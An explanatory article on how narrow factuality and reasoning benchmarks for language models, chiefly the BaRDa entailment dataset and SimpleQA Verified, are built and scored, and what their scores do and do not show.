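# The limits of narrow factuality and reasoning benchmarks

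## Science statements, entailment and what a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue text and answer questions. A benchmark for language models usually consists of a fixed list of questions (the items), an answer to each that the makers treat as correct (the gold label), and a rule for scoring the model's answers (the metric). The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label.

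People then use the score to support a claim, which usually covers more than the test items do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses the GSM8K test to illustrate the items, the metric and the claim. The items are grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric counts exact matches with the right answer, and the test's makers offer the score as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A reader can accept the count of right answers and still dispute the step from those word problems to mathematical reasoning in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability people use it to measure.

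Some benchmarks cover only a small part of what people mean by knowing facts or by reasoning. They test knowledge with short general sentences about the natural world, and reasoning by asking whether one sentence follows from a few others. A clear example is the Allen Institute for AI's Belief and Reasoning Dataset (BaRDa), which Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) presented in *BARDA*. A model may do much better or worse on other kinds of fact and inference than on these items.

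Typical science statements include "Metal conducts electricity", with the gold label "true", and "All solids float on water", with the gold label "false". An inference item combines several such sentences. For example, the premises "Armor is made of metal" and "Metal conducts electricity" are meant to support the hypothesis "Armor conducts electricity". The model has to answer whether the hypothesis follows from the premises.

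### What it means for a sentence to follow

The usual standard in these tests is textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined it for the first public contest on the task, in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) from PASCAL, a European research network. Under their definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H if people would typically infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) tightened this slightly, so that T entails H when a person who has read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". In BaRDa's version, the premises entail the hypothesis if a person would reasonably conclude it were the premises true. This allows the dataset to include false premises. For example, the inference from "dogs are birds" and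 "birds can fly" to "dogs can fly" has the gold label "yes".

Deductive validity is stricter. An inference is deductively valid when no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

One pair from the 2005 contest shows the gap between textual entailment and logical validity. The text describes a shootout in May 1993 at the airport in Guadalajara, Mexico, that killed seven people, including Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993, and the gold label is True. The organisers pointed out that the gunmen might only have wounded him in 1993, and he could have died some months later, in 1994. That possibility makes the inference logically invalid, but an ordinary reader would still draw it, so the pair counts as textual entailment.

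Another pair in the same set falls short of validity for a different reason. The text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, the hypothesis is that the national language of Yemen is Arabic, and the gold label is again True. The reader has to supply a premise about the languages of Arab states. Dagan and colleagues told their annotators to assume such common background knowledge (that a company has a chief executive, for example) but nothing highly specific, such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture. An entailment item can therefore test some factual knowledge along with the inference, even when its makers want to test only the inference.

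Because the definition is informal, people have to apply it, and the gold labels depend on their agreement. In 2005 a second judge looked at each pair without seeing its source and agreed with the first judge on roughly 80% of them. The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them then removed a further 13% or so that might have seemed controversial, so about a third of the original pairs were dropped. The remaining labels were reliable. Three of the participating groups rejudged parts of the data, or all of the test set, and matched the gold labels on 91 to 96% of the pairs. But a score on such data only describes performance on cases where people find it easy to agree.

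### Where these tests come from

The 2005 contest gave systems 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half True and half False, so answering True every time would score 50%. Most systems scored between 50 and 60%. A simple program that measured only how many words the two texts shared scored 56.8%, higher than most of the more elaborate entries, some of which used logical provers. On one subset, pairs of sentences from news articles covering the same story, accuracy reached 87%. The overall score therefore depended a good deal on the mix of pairs the organisers had chosen, and they warned that results would not directly predict performance in any particular application.

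According to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), the contests added a third label in 2008 and ran until 2011. A pair could now be labelled an entailment, a contradiction or neutral, and this three-label task is generally known as natural language inference. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) names two later and much larger collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, as the popular datasets for it. Scores on these datasets raised a worry similar to the earlier one about word overlap. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which BERT, an earlier language model, seemed to classify pairs mainly by surface patterns and statistical cues, and had trouble with pairs that differed substantially from its training data.

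The ARC dataset (2018) collects 7,787 grade-school science questions in multiple-choice form, and QASC (2019) is built around a list of core science facts that a system has to combine. Neither format shows how a system got from what it knows to its answer. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) tried to supply those missing steps in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. For 1,840 of the ARC questions, three trained annotators wrote out the reasoning behind the correct answer as a tree of small entailments, which took about 20 minutes per question. A typical step combines two premises. For example, a light wave that hits a reflective object is reflected, and a mirror is a kind of reflective object, so a light wave that hits a mirror is reflected. In most earlier datasets, a single sentence entailed the hypothesis, typically by paraphrase. The annotators' trees make up EntailmentBank, one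 of the sources of BaRDa's inferences.

Many of these benchmarks are now old, and developers seldom report results on them. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that developers have moved to general tests such as MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, so results for recent models on specific inference datasets are scarce. Scores also become less able to distinguish between models as a benchmark ages. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are within the expected noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and in 54.5% of those more than five years old, the age group of the inference test ANLI and the school-science test OpenBookQA. Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test is too coarse to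 separate them, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Right answers and right reasons

Ordinary question answering tests together whether a model has the facts right and whether it draws the right conclusions from them. Suppose a model correctly answers that armor conducts electricity. It may have combined the facts that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts electricity. But it may instead have combined the facts that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts heat. Those premises are also true, but the conclusion does not follow from them, and a test that marks only the final answer still gives full credit.

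It is harder to say how often this happens. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, had three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) write out their steps on questions from ARC and two other datasets. Three other language models then graded each step as correct, partly flawed or wrong. Depending on the model, 46% to 61% of the correct ARC answers came with reasoning that counted as flawed.

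These percentages depend on how Advani defined a flawed solution, which was one with an average step score below 0.8. Under that rule, one wrong step in four makes a solution flawed (0.75), while one wrong step in five does not (0.8), so the rate varies with the cut-off and with how many steps a model writes. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. The models are small and, by late 2026, old, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The results still support the more modest conclusion that accuracy on ARC did not reveal the flaws, whatever their true frequency.

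Items with only two possible answers, such as BaRDa's yes/no questions, make the problem worse, since a guess is right half the time. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports an extreme case for the model Gemma on one set of true/false questions. Of the outputs with a mistake in the reasoning, the final choice or both, about 96% had wrong reasoning steps but a correct final choice.

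Confusing factual accuracy with reasoning ability can lead readers to underestimate a model's reasoning as well as overestimate it. A model might reason that a giraffe is a mammal and mammals lay eggs, so a giraffe lays eggs. The conclusion is false, but the inference is valid and the error is in the second premise. The model would lose the mark on an ordinary science test, and someone reading the score as a measure of reasoning would wrongly blame its reasoning. Clark and colleagues therefore ask about each statement and each inference separately, and report an accuracy for both kinds of question.

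### What the items leave out

Splitting the score in two makes each half easier to interpret. It does nothing to widen the range of items. Content validity is the extent to which a test's items cover all the important aspects of the ability in question, and here BaRDa's makers are frank about the gaps. They write that they assess "a single class of statements" and "one type of reasoning", and they name five classes that the dataset omits:

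- Encyclopedic facts, which concern a particular person, place, work, date or event: "Paris is the capital of France."
- Assertions of several sentences: "Water evaporates from the sea. The vapour cools and forms clouds. The rain that falls from them is salty."
- Arithmetic: "A spider has eight legs, so three spiders have 24."
- Probabilistic or judgemental reasoning: "Nine in ten seeds of this kind sprout, so this one has about a 90% chance of sprouting."
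- Strict deduction: "No reptile has fur and every snake is a reptile, so no snake has fur."

The three kinds of reasoning on this list are examples, and there may well be others. The boundaries between them and textual entailment are not sharp. The inference about snakes is a valid deduction, but it is also a textual entailment because an ordinary reader would accept it, so it could appear in BaRDa. But BaRDa doesn't test whether a model can distinguish an inference that cannot fail from one that is merely reasonable. Similarly, the 2006 definition of entailment includes the words "most likely", but a yes/no item doesn't require a model to estimate how likely a conclusion is.

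## BaRDa: how it tests facts and reasoning, and what its scores show

Even within the range BaRDa covers, its scores need some interpreting. A program that answered "yes" to every question would get 74% of the facts and 60% of the inferences right, and the weakest of the four models Clark and colleagues tested in 2023 did little better. The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers collected and labelled the items.

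### Building the dataset

BaRDa contains 3,000 inferences averaging three sentences each, or 9,000 statements. Gold labels mark 6,681 statements as true and 2,319 as false. Each inference has a separate gold label for whether its hypothesis follows from its premises, regardless of whether the sentences are true. By these labels, 1,787 inferences are good and 1,213 are bad. Clark and colleagues also call these inferences valid and invalid, but by the looser standard of textual entailment.

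EntailmentBank, the collection of human-written explanations for science exam answers, supplied 500 of the inferences. The researchers took only the top step of each explanation, which reaches the correct answer, and assumed that its sentences were true and the step was good.

To get bad examples, Clark and colleagues used the wrong answers to the same exam questions. They gave these to Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to write the best supporting premises it can for a hypothesis, even a false one. Entailer produced 1,000 inferences this way. The researchers reasoned that because each conclusion was false, a premise was false, the inference was bad, or both. The remaining 1,500 inferences came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which wrote premises for core science facts from the QASC dataset. For these, the researchers took the conclusions to be true but left open whether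 GPT-3's premises were true and whether they supported the conclusions.

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then labelled the output of Entailer and GPT-3. Three workers independently rated each inference and each statement whose truth was not yet settled, and the majority vote became the gold label.

With three raters, a yes/no question always has a majority answer, even when people disagree a good deal, as they did on the inferences. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), who include BaRDa's three authors, had access to the full pools of ratings that BaRDa draws on. Raters gave the same answer 70% of the time on about 3,700 inferences from Entailer and 61% of the time on about 24,400 from GPT-3. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level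 expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.34 and 0.31 respectively. BaRDa's makers therefore selected items with high agreement, and Weir and colleagues report that they discarded a large fraction of the ratings because agreement was low. This selection makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means that the scores, like those in the 2005 entailment contest, describe the cases on which people readily agree.

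Clark and colleagues sort the inferences into four types. In the two-letter codes below, the first letter is T if every sentence in the inference is true and F if at least one is false. The second letter is T if the inference is good and F if it is bad.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TT | 1,178 | Armor is made of metal, and metal conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity. |
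| TF | 541 | Armor is made of metal, and metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity. |
| FT | 609 | Armor is made of wood, and wood conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity. |
| FF | 672 | Armor is made of metal, and metal conducts electricity, so armor conducts water. |

BaRDa includes all four types of item to detect the content effect, the tendency to judge an inference by whether its sentences are believable. A model that does this gets the right answer on TT and FF items but the wrong one on TF and FT items. If the dataset had only true facts and good inferences, such a model would score as well as one that judges the inference itself.

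The paper misstates where some of the types came from. Clark and colleagues describe Entailer's 1,000 inferences as a mixture of TF and FF, but Entailer's conclusions are false by design, and TF requires every sentence to be true. The totals also suggest a mistake, since only 541 TF items exist and 500 of them come from an extra batch of GPT-3 output that the researchers added to balance the dataset. If Entailer's items are instead FT and FF, the totals are consistent, and the other 1,000 GPT-3 items consist of 678 TT, 41 TF and 281 with a false sentence.

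The correction means that every TF item came from GPT-3, while about four in five of the items with a false sentence came from Entailer. A model may therefore do worse on one type than on another because of the truth of the sentences, or because the two programs wrote different sorts of bad inference.

### The prompts

Clark and colleagues put each statement to the model as a question beginning "Is it true that". Before the question, they give the model ten worked examples, five answered yes and five answered no, and instruct it to reply with a single word.

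The prompt for inferences, which Weir and colleagues reprint in full, is longer. It warns that some of the facts may be false, and asks the model to imagine a world in which they are true and judge whether the conclusion "reasonably follows". It again includes ten worked examples, seven with the answer yes. One of the three with the answer no has the premises that vegetables are plants and cabbages are plants, and the conclusion that cabbages are vegetables. All three statements are true, so a model that learns from this example should not treat a true conclusion as enough for a yes.

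Another example shows how generous the standard is. One inference that counts as good in BaRDa has the premises that animals have to breathe to stay alive and that no living thing can do without water, and concludes that animals need water. The first premise doesn't help establish the conclusion, and the premise that would, that animals are living things, is missing. A logician would reject the inference as written, though most people would accept it.

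A program then searches the reply for "yes" or "no". The 2023 models therefore answered almost immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, and the scores measure how well they did when answering this way.

### The three metrics

Factual accuracy is a model's accuracy on the 9,000 statements, and reasoning accuracy is its accuracy on the 3,000 inferences. Clark and colleagues suggest that these scores can serve as indirect measures of an AI system's truthfulness and honesty.

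Consistency doesn't use gold labels at all. It compares the model's answers with each other. For an inference r, write $p_r = T$ if the model accepts the premises and $h_r = F$ if it rejects the hypothesis. The paper defines the violation rate as

$$\tau = \frac{|\{r : p_r = T,\ h_r = F\}|}{|\{r : p_r = T\}|}$$

and consistency as $1 - \tau$. As printed, this formula has a gap. A model that accepts that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts electricity, and denies that armor conducts water, would count as inconsistent, although the denied conclusion never followed. The percentages in the paper's results avoid the problem, because Clark and colleagues restrict them to inferences that the model itself accepts as good:

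$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{inferences where the model accepts premises, inference and hypothesis}}{\text{inferences where the model accepts premises and inference}}$$

The first version of the paper illustrates the scoring with three simplified inferences and an imaginary model. In the first, a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic, so a penny is magnetic. In the second, a giraffe is a mammal and mammals lay eggs, so a giraffe lays eggs. In the third, Phobos is a moon and moons orbit planets, so Phobos orbits Mars. The model accepts all three inferences and every statement except "mammals lay eggs" and "Phobos orbits Mars". Clark and colleagues give it 8 out of 9 for facts and 2 out of 3 for reasoning, since the Phobos inference is bad because Mars does not appear in its premises. The model scores 1 out of 2 for consistency. The giraffe inference is not counted because the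 model rejects a premise, the penny inference is consistent, and the Phobos inference is not.

Three of the nine gold labels in this illustration are wrong. It labels "copper is magnetic" and "a penny is magnetic" true, though a magnet does not pick up copper, and "Phobos orbits Mars" false, though Phobos is one of the two moons of Mars. With the right labels, the imaginary model gets 5 of 9 facts right, or 56%, instead of the paper's 89%. The reasoning score stays at 2 out of 3, because it doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true, and so does consistency, because it uses no gold labels. But the penny inference changes type from TT to FT, and the Phobos inference from FF to TF. These made-up examples don't show how often the real labels are wrong, but they show that a wrong factual label can distort a breakdown by type without changing the overall reasoning score.

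### The 2023 scores and three trivial strategies

Clark and colleagues tested four OpenAI models: two versions of GPT-3 (the 6.7-billion-parameter curie and the full-size davinci), GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and GPT-4. All four are now several generations old, so their scores are useful mainly for what they show about the test. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the label counts for two hypothetical programs. The first answers yes to everything. The second labels every fact correctly but cannot reason, and it labels an inference good exactly when all its sentences are true.

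| | Factual accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 74.1 | 63.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 80.6 | 78.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 93.1 |
| Yes to everything | 74.2 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Perfect facts, no reasoning | 100 | 61.7 | 100 |

Always answering "true" gets 6,681 of the 9,000 statements right (74.2%). Curie scored 74.1%. Without this baseline, a reader could take Curie's score to mean that it knew about three quarters of elementary science.

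Curie seems to have told true statements from false ones a little better than chance, though plain accuracy hides this. The counts behind its consistency score show that it accepted the premises and the inference in 2,649 cases, and the hypothesis as well in 2,598 of those. Assuming two premises per inference, it must have accepted at least 7,896 of the 9,000 statements and rejected at most 1,104. Its total of right answers is almost the same as for a program that always says yes, so its rejections must have been about half right and half wrong, with at most 550 or so of each. BaRDa has far fewer false statements than true ones, so if curie did reject 550 of each, it rejected 24% of the false statements and only 8% of the true ones. It still made striking errors, such as rejecting "Frozen water is solid water" and accepting "All solids float on water".

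GPT-4 scored 87.1% on factual accuracy, so it misjudged 12.9% of statements, half as many as a program that always says yes (25.8%). This is a real gain, but a smaller one than it appears from the score alone.

For inferences, always answering "good" scores 59.6% (1,787 out of 3,000). The program with perfect facts and no reasoning gets all the TT and FF items right and all the others wrong, so it scores 61.7% ((1,178 + 672)/3,000). Curie's 63.1% is barely above either figure. Davinci, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score clearly above both, so neither strategy alone can explain their results. They may still have used such strategies some of the time, and their scores on the four types of item give some idea of how often.

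### Where GPT-4's 79.2% comes from

The reasoning accuracy of each model differs enormously from one type of inference to another.

| | TT (%) | TF (%) | FT (%) | FF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 96.3 | 10.4 | 96.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 93.6 | 34.0 | 83.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4 | 31.1 | 58.1 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | 92.1 | 42.1 | 75.2 | 90.0 |

Multiplying GPT-4's percentages by the number of items of each type gives about 1,085 correct answers on TT, 228 on TF, 458 on FT and 605 on FF. These total 2,376 out of 3,000, which matches the published score of 79.2%.

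GPT-4 is weakest on TF items, where all the sentences are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. It got 42.1% of them right, which is worse than chance, and accepted about 313 of these 541 bad inferences. TF items make up 18% of the dataset but account for half of GPT-4's reasoning errors. When a bad inference contained a false sentence, GPT-4 accepted it only 10% of the time.

The content effect predicts this pattern. It also predicts the smaller difference among the good inferences, where GPT-4 accepted 92.1% of those with only true sentences and 75.2% of those with a false one. A model that judged inferences without being influenced by the truth of their sentences would show no such gaps, if the items were otherwise equally hard.

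The bad inferences in the two groups may not have been equally easy to spot. GPT-3 generated all the TF items as support for true conclusions. If its premises were true and on topic but fell slightly short of what the conclusion needed, the flaw would be easy to miss. Entailer generated arguments for wrong exam answers, and its bad inferences may have been more obvious. A cleaner test would keep the form of an inference fixed and change only its content, as experiments with syllogisms do. BaRDa's 42.1% is good evidence that GPT-4 often accepted arguments whose true premises didn't support the conclusion, but weaker evidence about why.

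Curie's scores are simpler to explain because it accepted nearly every inference, answering yes about 92% of the time. It therefore did very well on the good inferences and very badly on the bad ones, and Clark and colleagues explain its scores the same way. For example, it accepted the inference that galaxies have stars because galaxies and stars are both celestial bodies.

The breakdown also helps explain why the older davinci beat GPT-3.5 by 6.2 points, the one result that surprised the researchers. The gap is about 184 inferences, about 154 of them FT items, where the inference is good but a sentence is false. GPT-3.5 seems to have had trouble accepting arguments that contain a false sentence, despite the instruction to imagine a world where the facts hold. This might be a weakness in reasoning or a failure to follow the instruction, and BaRDa cannot distinguish the two.

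Because the types differ so much, the overall score depends on how many of each the dataset contains. If Clark and colleagues had not added the extra 500 TF items, and if those items were about as hard as the other 41, GPT-4 would have scored about 86.6%, slightly below davinci's 86.8%. If all four types had equal weight, GPT-4 would have scored 74.9%, ahead of davinci's 73.0%. Equal weighting has the advantage that both trivial strategies score exactly 50%, but no mix is the correct one.

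### Whether GPT-4 really beat davinci

There is also ordinary sampling error. If the 3,000 inferences are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{3000}}$$

At $p = 0.792$, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. GPT-4's range is then roughly 77.7 to 80.7, and davinci's is 76.5 to 79.5. The scores are only 1.2 points apart, so the ranges overlap for most of their length.

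Overlapping ranges don't settle whether GPT-4 was better than davinci, since both models answered the same questions. Only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong help compare them, and GPT-4 came out ahead on these by about 36. That lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if there were fewer than about 340 such items. The published figures don't include the number, but the breakdown by type implies at least 170 or so, and it would be about 1,000 if the two models' errors were unrelated. Models tend to share some of their errors, so the number is probably in between, and most of that range is above 340. The safest reading is that BaRDa did not show GPT-4 to be better than davinci at this kind of reasoning overall.

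The two models behaved differently, though. GPT-4 was 8 to 9 points better at rejecting bad inferences, both with true sentences and with false ones. Davinci was 8 points better at accepting good inferences that contained a false sentence. Sampling error would not easily explain any of these differences, and they nearly cancel in the total. Part of the contrast may be that GPT-4 rejected inferences more often overall. It accepted 64% of all inferences and davinci accepted 70%, while the gold labels mark 60% as good.

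The margin is narrower for factual accuracy, at about 0.9 points for curie and 0.7 for GPT-4, because that score uses three times as many items. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, since sentences in the same inference share a topic, and a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. The differences of 4.5 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and of 6.5 between curie and davinci, are far too large for this to matter.

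None of these margins covers errors in the labels or the effect of the prompt. A bigger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the other two.

### Why curie's 98.1% consistency is no achievement

Curie scored lowest on facts and on reasoning but highest on consistency. Under BaRDa's measure, a model is inconsistent when it accepts the premises and the inference but rejects the hypothesis, so a model that rejects almost nothing is rarely inconsistent. Curie accepted every part of 2,598 inferences, although only 1,178 in the dataset consist of true sentences and a good inference. GPT-4 accepted every part of 1,251.

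Clark and colleagues warn that a model can be trivially consistent by calling every statement true or every statement false. A model that calls every statement false never accepts a premise, so it has no inferences on which to contradict itself. They advise reading consistency together with the two accuracy scores.

That advice helps with curie, but it isn't quite enough. The program with perfect facts and no reasoning has 100% consistency and 100% factual accuracy, yet its reasoning is hardly better than that of a program that always says yes. The denominators also vary, with curie's percentage covering 2,649 inferences, GPT-4's 1,344 and GPT-3.5's 1,293. Each model's own answers determine which inferences it is scored on, so a model that accepts only when its confidence is very high would get an easier set than a model that accepts at lower confidence.

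GPT-3.5's 86.2% is more informative than curie's 98.1%. In 178 cases, GPT-3.5 labeled the premises true and the inference valid but labeled the conclusion false. These answers are contradictory if beliefs are simply yes or no, but a reasoner with coherent degrees of belief can give the same answers when several fairly likely premises support a conclusion that is less likely than any of them.

### Errors and ambiguity in the gold labels

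Clark and colleagues attach four caveats to their results and describe the work as "best viewed as a first step". Two of the caveats are the gaps in range already described, one for statements and one for reasoning. The third is that the gold labels for both facts and inferences are "necessarily noisy". The fourth is that the models' performance is limited by the prompts that explain the task, so better prompts or more examples might change the scores. They point out that all four models got the same prompts, which helps keep the comparison fair.

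The BaRDa paper attributes most of the noise to ambiguity. "A desk is usually short in length" has no clear truth value without knowing what to compare the desk with. "An iron nail has a higher conductivity than other materials" is true of some materials and false of others. "Ice cream is left out of a freezer" describes an event and makes no general claim, so it can't be marked true or false. Inferences can be ambiguous too. One goes from the premises that plutonium is radioactive and not fissile to the conclusion that it is dangerous. Sensible people will differ on whether that is reasonable, because it depends on how much they are willing to fill in about radioactivity.

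Some of GPT-4's listed errors look like mistakes in the gold labels. GPT-4 labeled "If you lose weight, you will be happier" and "soil does not contain energy" false, but the gold label for both is true, even though soil holds heat and chemical energy. Clark and colleagues attribute these errors to ambiguous, vague or subjective statements, but on any ordinary reading GPT-4 gave the better answers. One of curie's supposedly obvious errors is also debatable. It labeled the claim that the moon revolves around the sun true, and the moon does so along with the Earth. Other errors are clear, such as when GPT-4 labeled "Humans have hearts" false.

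To measure the effect of unclear cases, the researchers also scored the models on 3,275 statements that all the crowdworkers had marked true. Factual accuracy rose for every model, from 87.1% to 91.9% for GPT-4 and from 74.1% to 84.2% for curie. But if every statement in this subset is true, the rise can't be attributed simply to removing unclear cases, because the subset doesn't test whether a model can spot a falsehood. A program that always answered "true" would score 100% on it, and GPT-4's score would mean only that it rejected about one clear truth in twelve.

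Curie's figures don't fit this description well. If it were accurate, Curie would have made over 500 of its roughly 550 wrong rejections on the statements that people found clearest. The subset may therefore also contain statements that the workers unanimously marked false. Either way, the comparison doesn't give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

Without an estimate of how many factual labels are wrong, nobody knows the highest meaningful score on BaRDa. If 5% were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and a model that scored higher would be reproducing some of the crowdworkers' mistakes. Such errors would matter a lot when comparing two recent models that both scored in the nineties, but they hardly affect a comparison between curie and GPT-4.

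More careful procedures don't remove the problem, as a recent check of the P-FOLIO dataset shows. P-FOLIO contains logic problems with solutions in which people wrote out every step and named the premises it uses. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) used a language model to translate the steps into formal logic, then checked them with a theorem prover. Only 202 of 386 solutions (52.3%) passed every check. Most of the faults were minor. Of 230 steps that didn't follow from the premises their writers had named, 191 did follow from the problem's full set of premises. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset. These rates don't carry over to BaRDa, whose labels come from votes on single steps. But people left gaps in their reasoning even on P-FOLIO's problems,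 where logic determines the answer, and BaRDa's raters had only their sense of what is reasonable to guide them.

### How far the result depends on the standard

Weir and colleagues think that vague instructions caused much of the disagreement among BaRDa's raters, who had to say only whether the "reasoning goes wrong". In the unfiltered pools, they found many inferences labelled good that were fallacious or had redundant or irrelevant premises. They wrote a stricter procedure, in which a rater scores each premise from 1 to 5 for truth, relevance and redundancy, then scores the whole inference from 1 to 5 using more than 30 specific checks. Four of the researchers labelled about 1,000 new inferences this way. Before discussing their differences, they agreed 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.53. This was better than the agreement in either of BaRDa's source pools, but still well short of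 full agreement.

They also ran a later version of GPT-4 on BaRDa. With BaRDa's own prompt, the model accepted 85% of the good inferences, and 82% of the inferences it accepted were good. These figures are close to the 86% and 80% in the 2023 breakdown, so the original result holds up. When the researchers gave GPT-4 their own rubric and counted only a score of 5 as acceptance, it accepted just 31% of BaRDa's good inferences. Counting scores of 4 as well raised this to 70%.

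Only part of this drop comes from strictness about reasoning. Under the rubric, an inference with an untrue premise gets at most 3 points, even if the reasoning would be perfect with a true premise. About a third of BaRDa's good inferences (609 of 1,787) contain a false sentence, so a model that followed the rubric would reject most of those. The rubric therefore mixes factual accuracy with reasoning, which BaRDa was designed to separate. Still, the 31% and 70% scores come from the same model, instructions and items, and differ only in where one draws the line between a perfect argument and a slightly incomplete one.

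The effect is just as large in the other direction. With BaRDa's prompt, 40% of the new school science inferences that GPT-4 accepted were good by the stricter standard, compared with 82% on BaRDa. The new set has far fewer good inferences, about 27% overall, because its makers didn't select for cases on which people easily agree. Someone who relied on the BaRDa figure when using GPT-4 to check unselected arguments would have expected about one accepted argument in five to be bad, but three in five were bad by the stricter standard.

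Another result bears on what kind of ability BaRDa requires. A much smaller, ready-made classifier that only judges entailment accepted 90% of BaRDa's good inferences, and 76% of the inferences it accepted were good. If these figures cover the whole dataset, its reasoning accuracy was about 77%, compared with GPT-4's 80% in the same experiment. The classifier may have had a head start, because its training data included material from QASC and ARC, the datasets from which BaRDa's hypotheses come. Even so, a program that can't do arithmetic, write a paragraph or answer an open question came within a few points of a general model on the reasoning half of BaRDa.

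### Recent models

No one seems to have published BaRDa scores for a model released in 2025 or 2026, and the 2024 results from Weir and colleagues are the latest available. Recent models have not necessarily mastered the task. *Lost in Inference* (2025) found that entailment tests in general still distinguished well between models and that not all were saturated.

Related tests suggest that the weakness behind GPT-4's 42.1% is now much smaller in the best models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), believability shifted accuracy by less than 2 points in the strongest of 14 models and by up to 46.9 points in weaker ones. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), the small model GPT-5-mini got 99.7% of syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions right. However, syllogisms have a fixed form and a definite answer, while many of BaRDa's bad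 inferences are bad because they omit a premise that most readers would supply without noticing. A model can be perfect at syllogisms and still disagree with the crowdworkers about these inferences.

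## Encyclopedic facts: SimpleQA Verified and WikiProfile

BaRDa's statements about the world are general, such as "metal conducts electricity". A good score on them is poor evidence that a model knows encyclopedic facts, such as a particular person's date of birth.

A model that has learned that metals conduct electricity can infer that copper and tin do. No general principle implies that the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1896. A model might guess the right decade from other facts about him, but to get the day right it almost certainly has to have seen the date in a text.

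Some facts also appear in far more texts than others. Many textbooks and web pages explain in different words that metal conducts electricity, while perhaps only a handful record that Matija Radović played 25 games for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. There are also vast numbers of such obscure facts, since everyone with a biography has a birthday, a birthplace and a first job. Any test covers a tiny sample of them, so the scores depend heavily on which facts the test makers picked.

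### Questions picked to be hard

Racim's birthday and Radović's 25 games are both answers in SimpleQA Verified, a test of 1,000 questions that Google researchers cut down from SimpleQA, a larger OpenAI test from 2024. Models get no list of options and have to answer without looking anything up. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleQA Verified* that models with search tools get nearly everything right, so the test is only useful for measuring what a model has in memory. Only 3.7% of the questions require reasoning, and only 7.3% need more than one step, such as working out the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife.

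The research group Epoch AI runs the test independently. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page lists the share of questions on each topic: 18% politics, 16% science and technology, 15% art, 12% sports, 11% geography, 10% music, 5% history and 14% other subjects. About a fifth of the answers are dates, a fifth are people and a fifth are numbers. The science questions can be quite unlike BaRDa's science statements. For example, one question is how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913 (200).

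The scores are low partly by design. Every question in the original SimpleQA was one that at least one of the GPT-4 models OpenAI used while collecting the data had answered incorrectly, so low accuracy on the test did not describe the models' knowledge in general. The Decoder (2024), a news site, missed this and had to correct its report.

Haas and colleagues then selected for difficulty again. Many of the 4,326 original questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. When the researchers chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. They also removed questions whose sources disagreed and those relying on websites whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their content. They then dropped the 73 questions that all three models could answer from the remaining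 1,073.

This last step alone lowered the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 58.4 to 55.6. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers, instead of requiring an exact match, raised its score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. For example, the old answer key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, so 8,333 was wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

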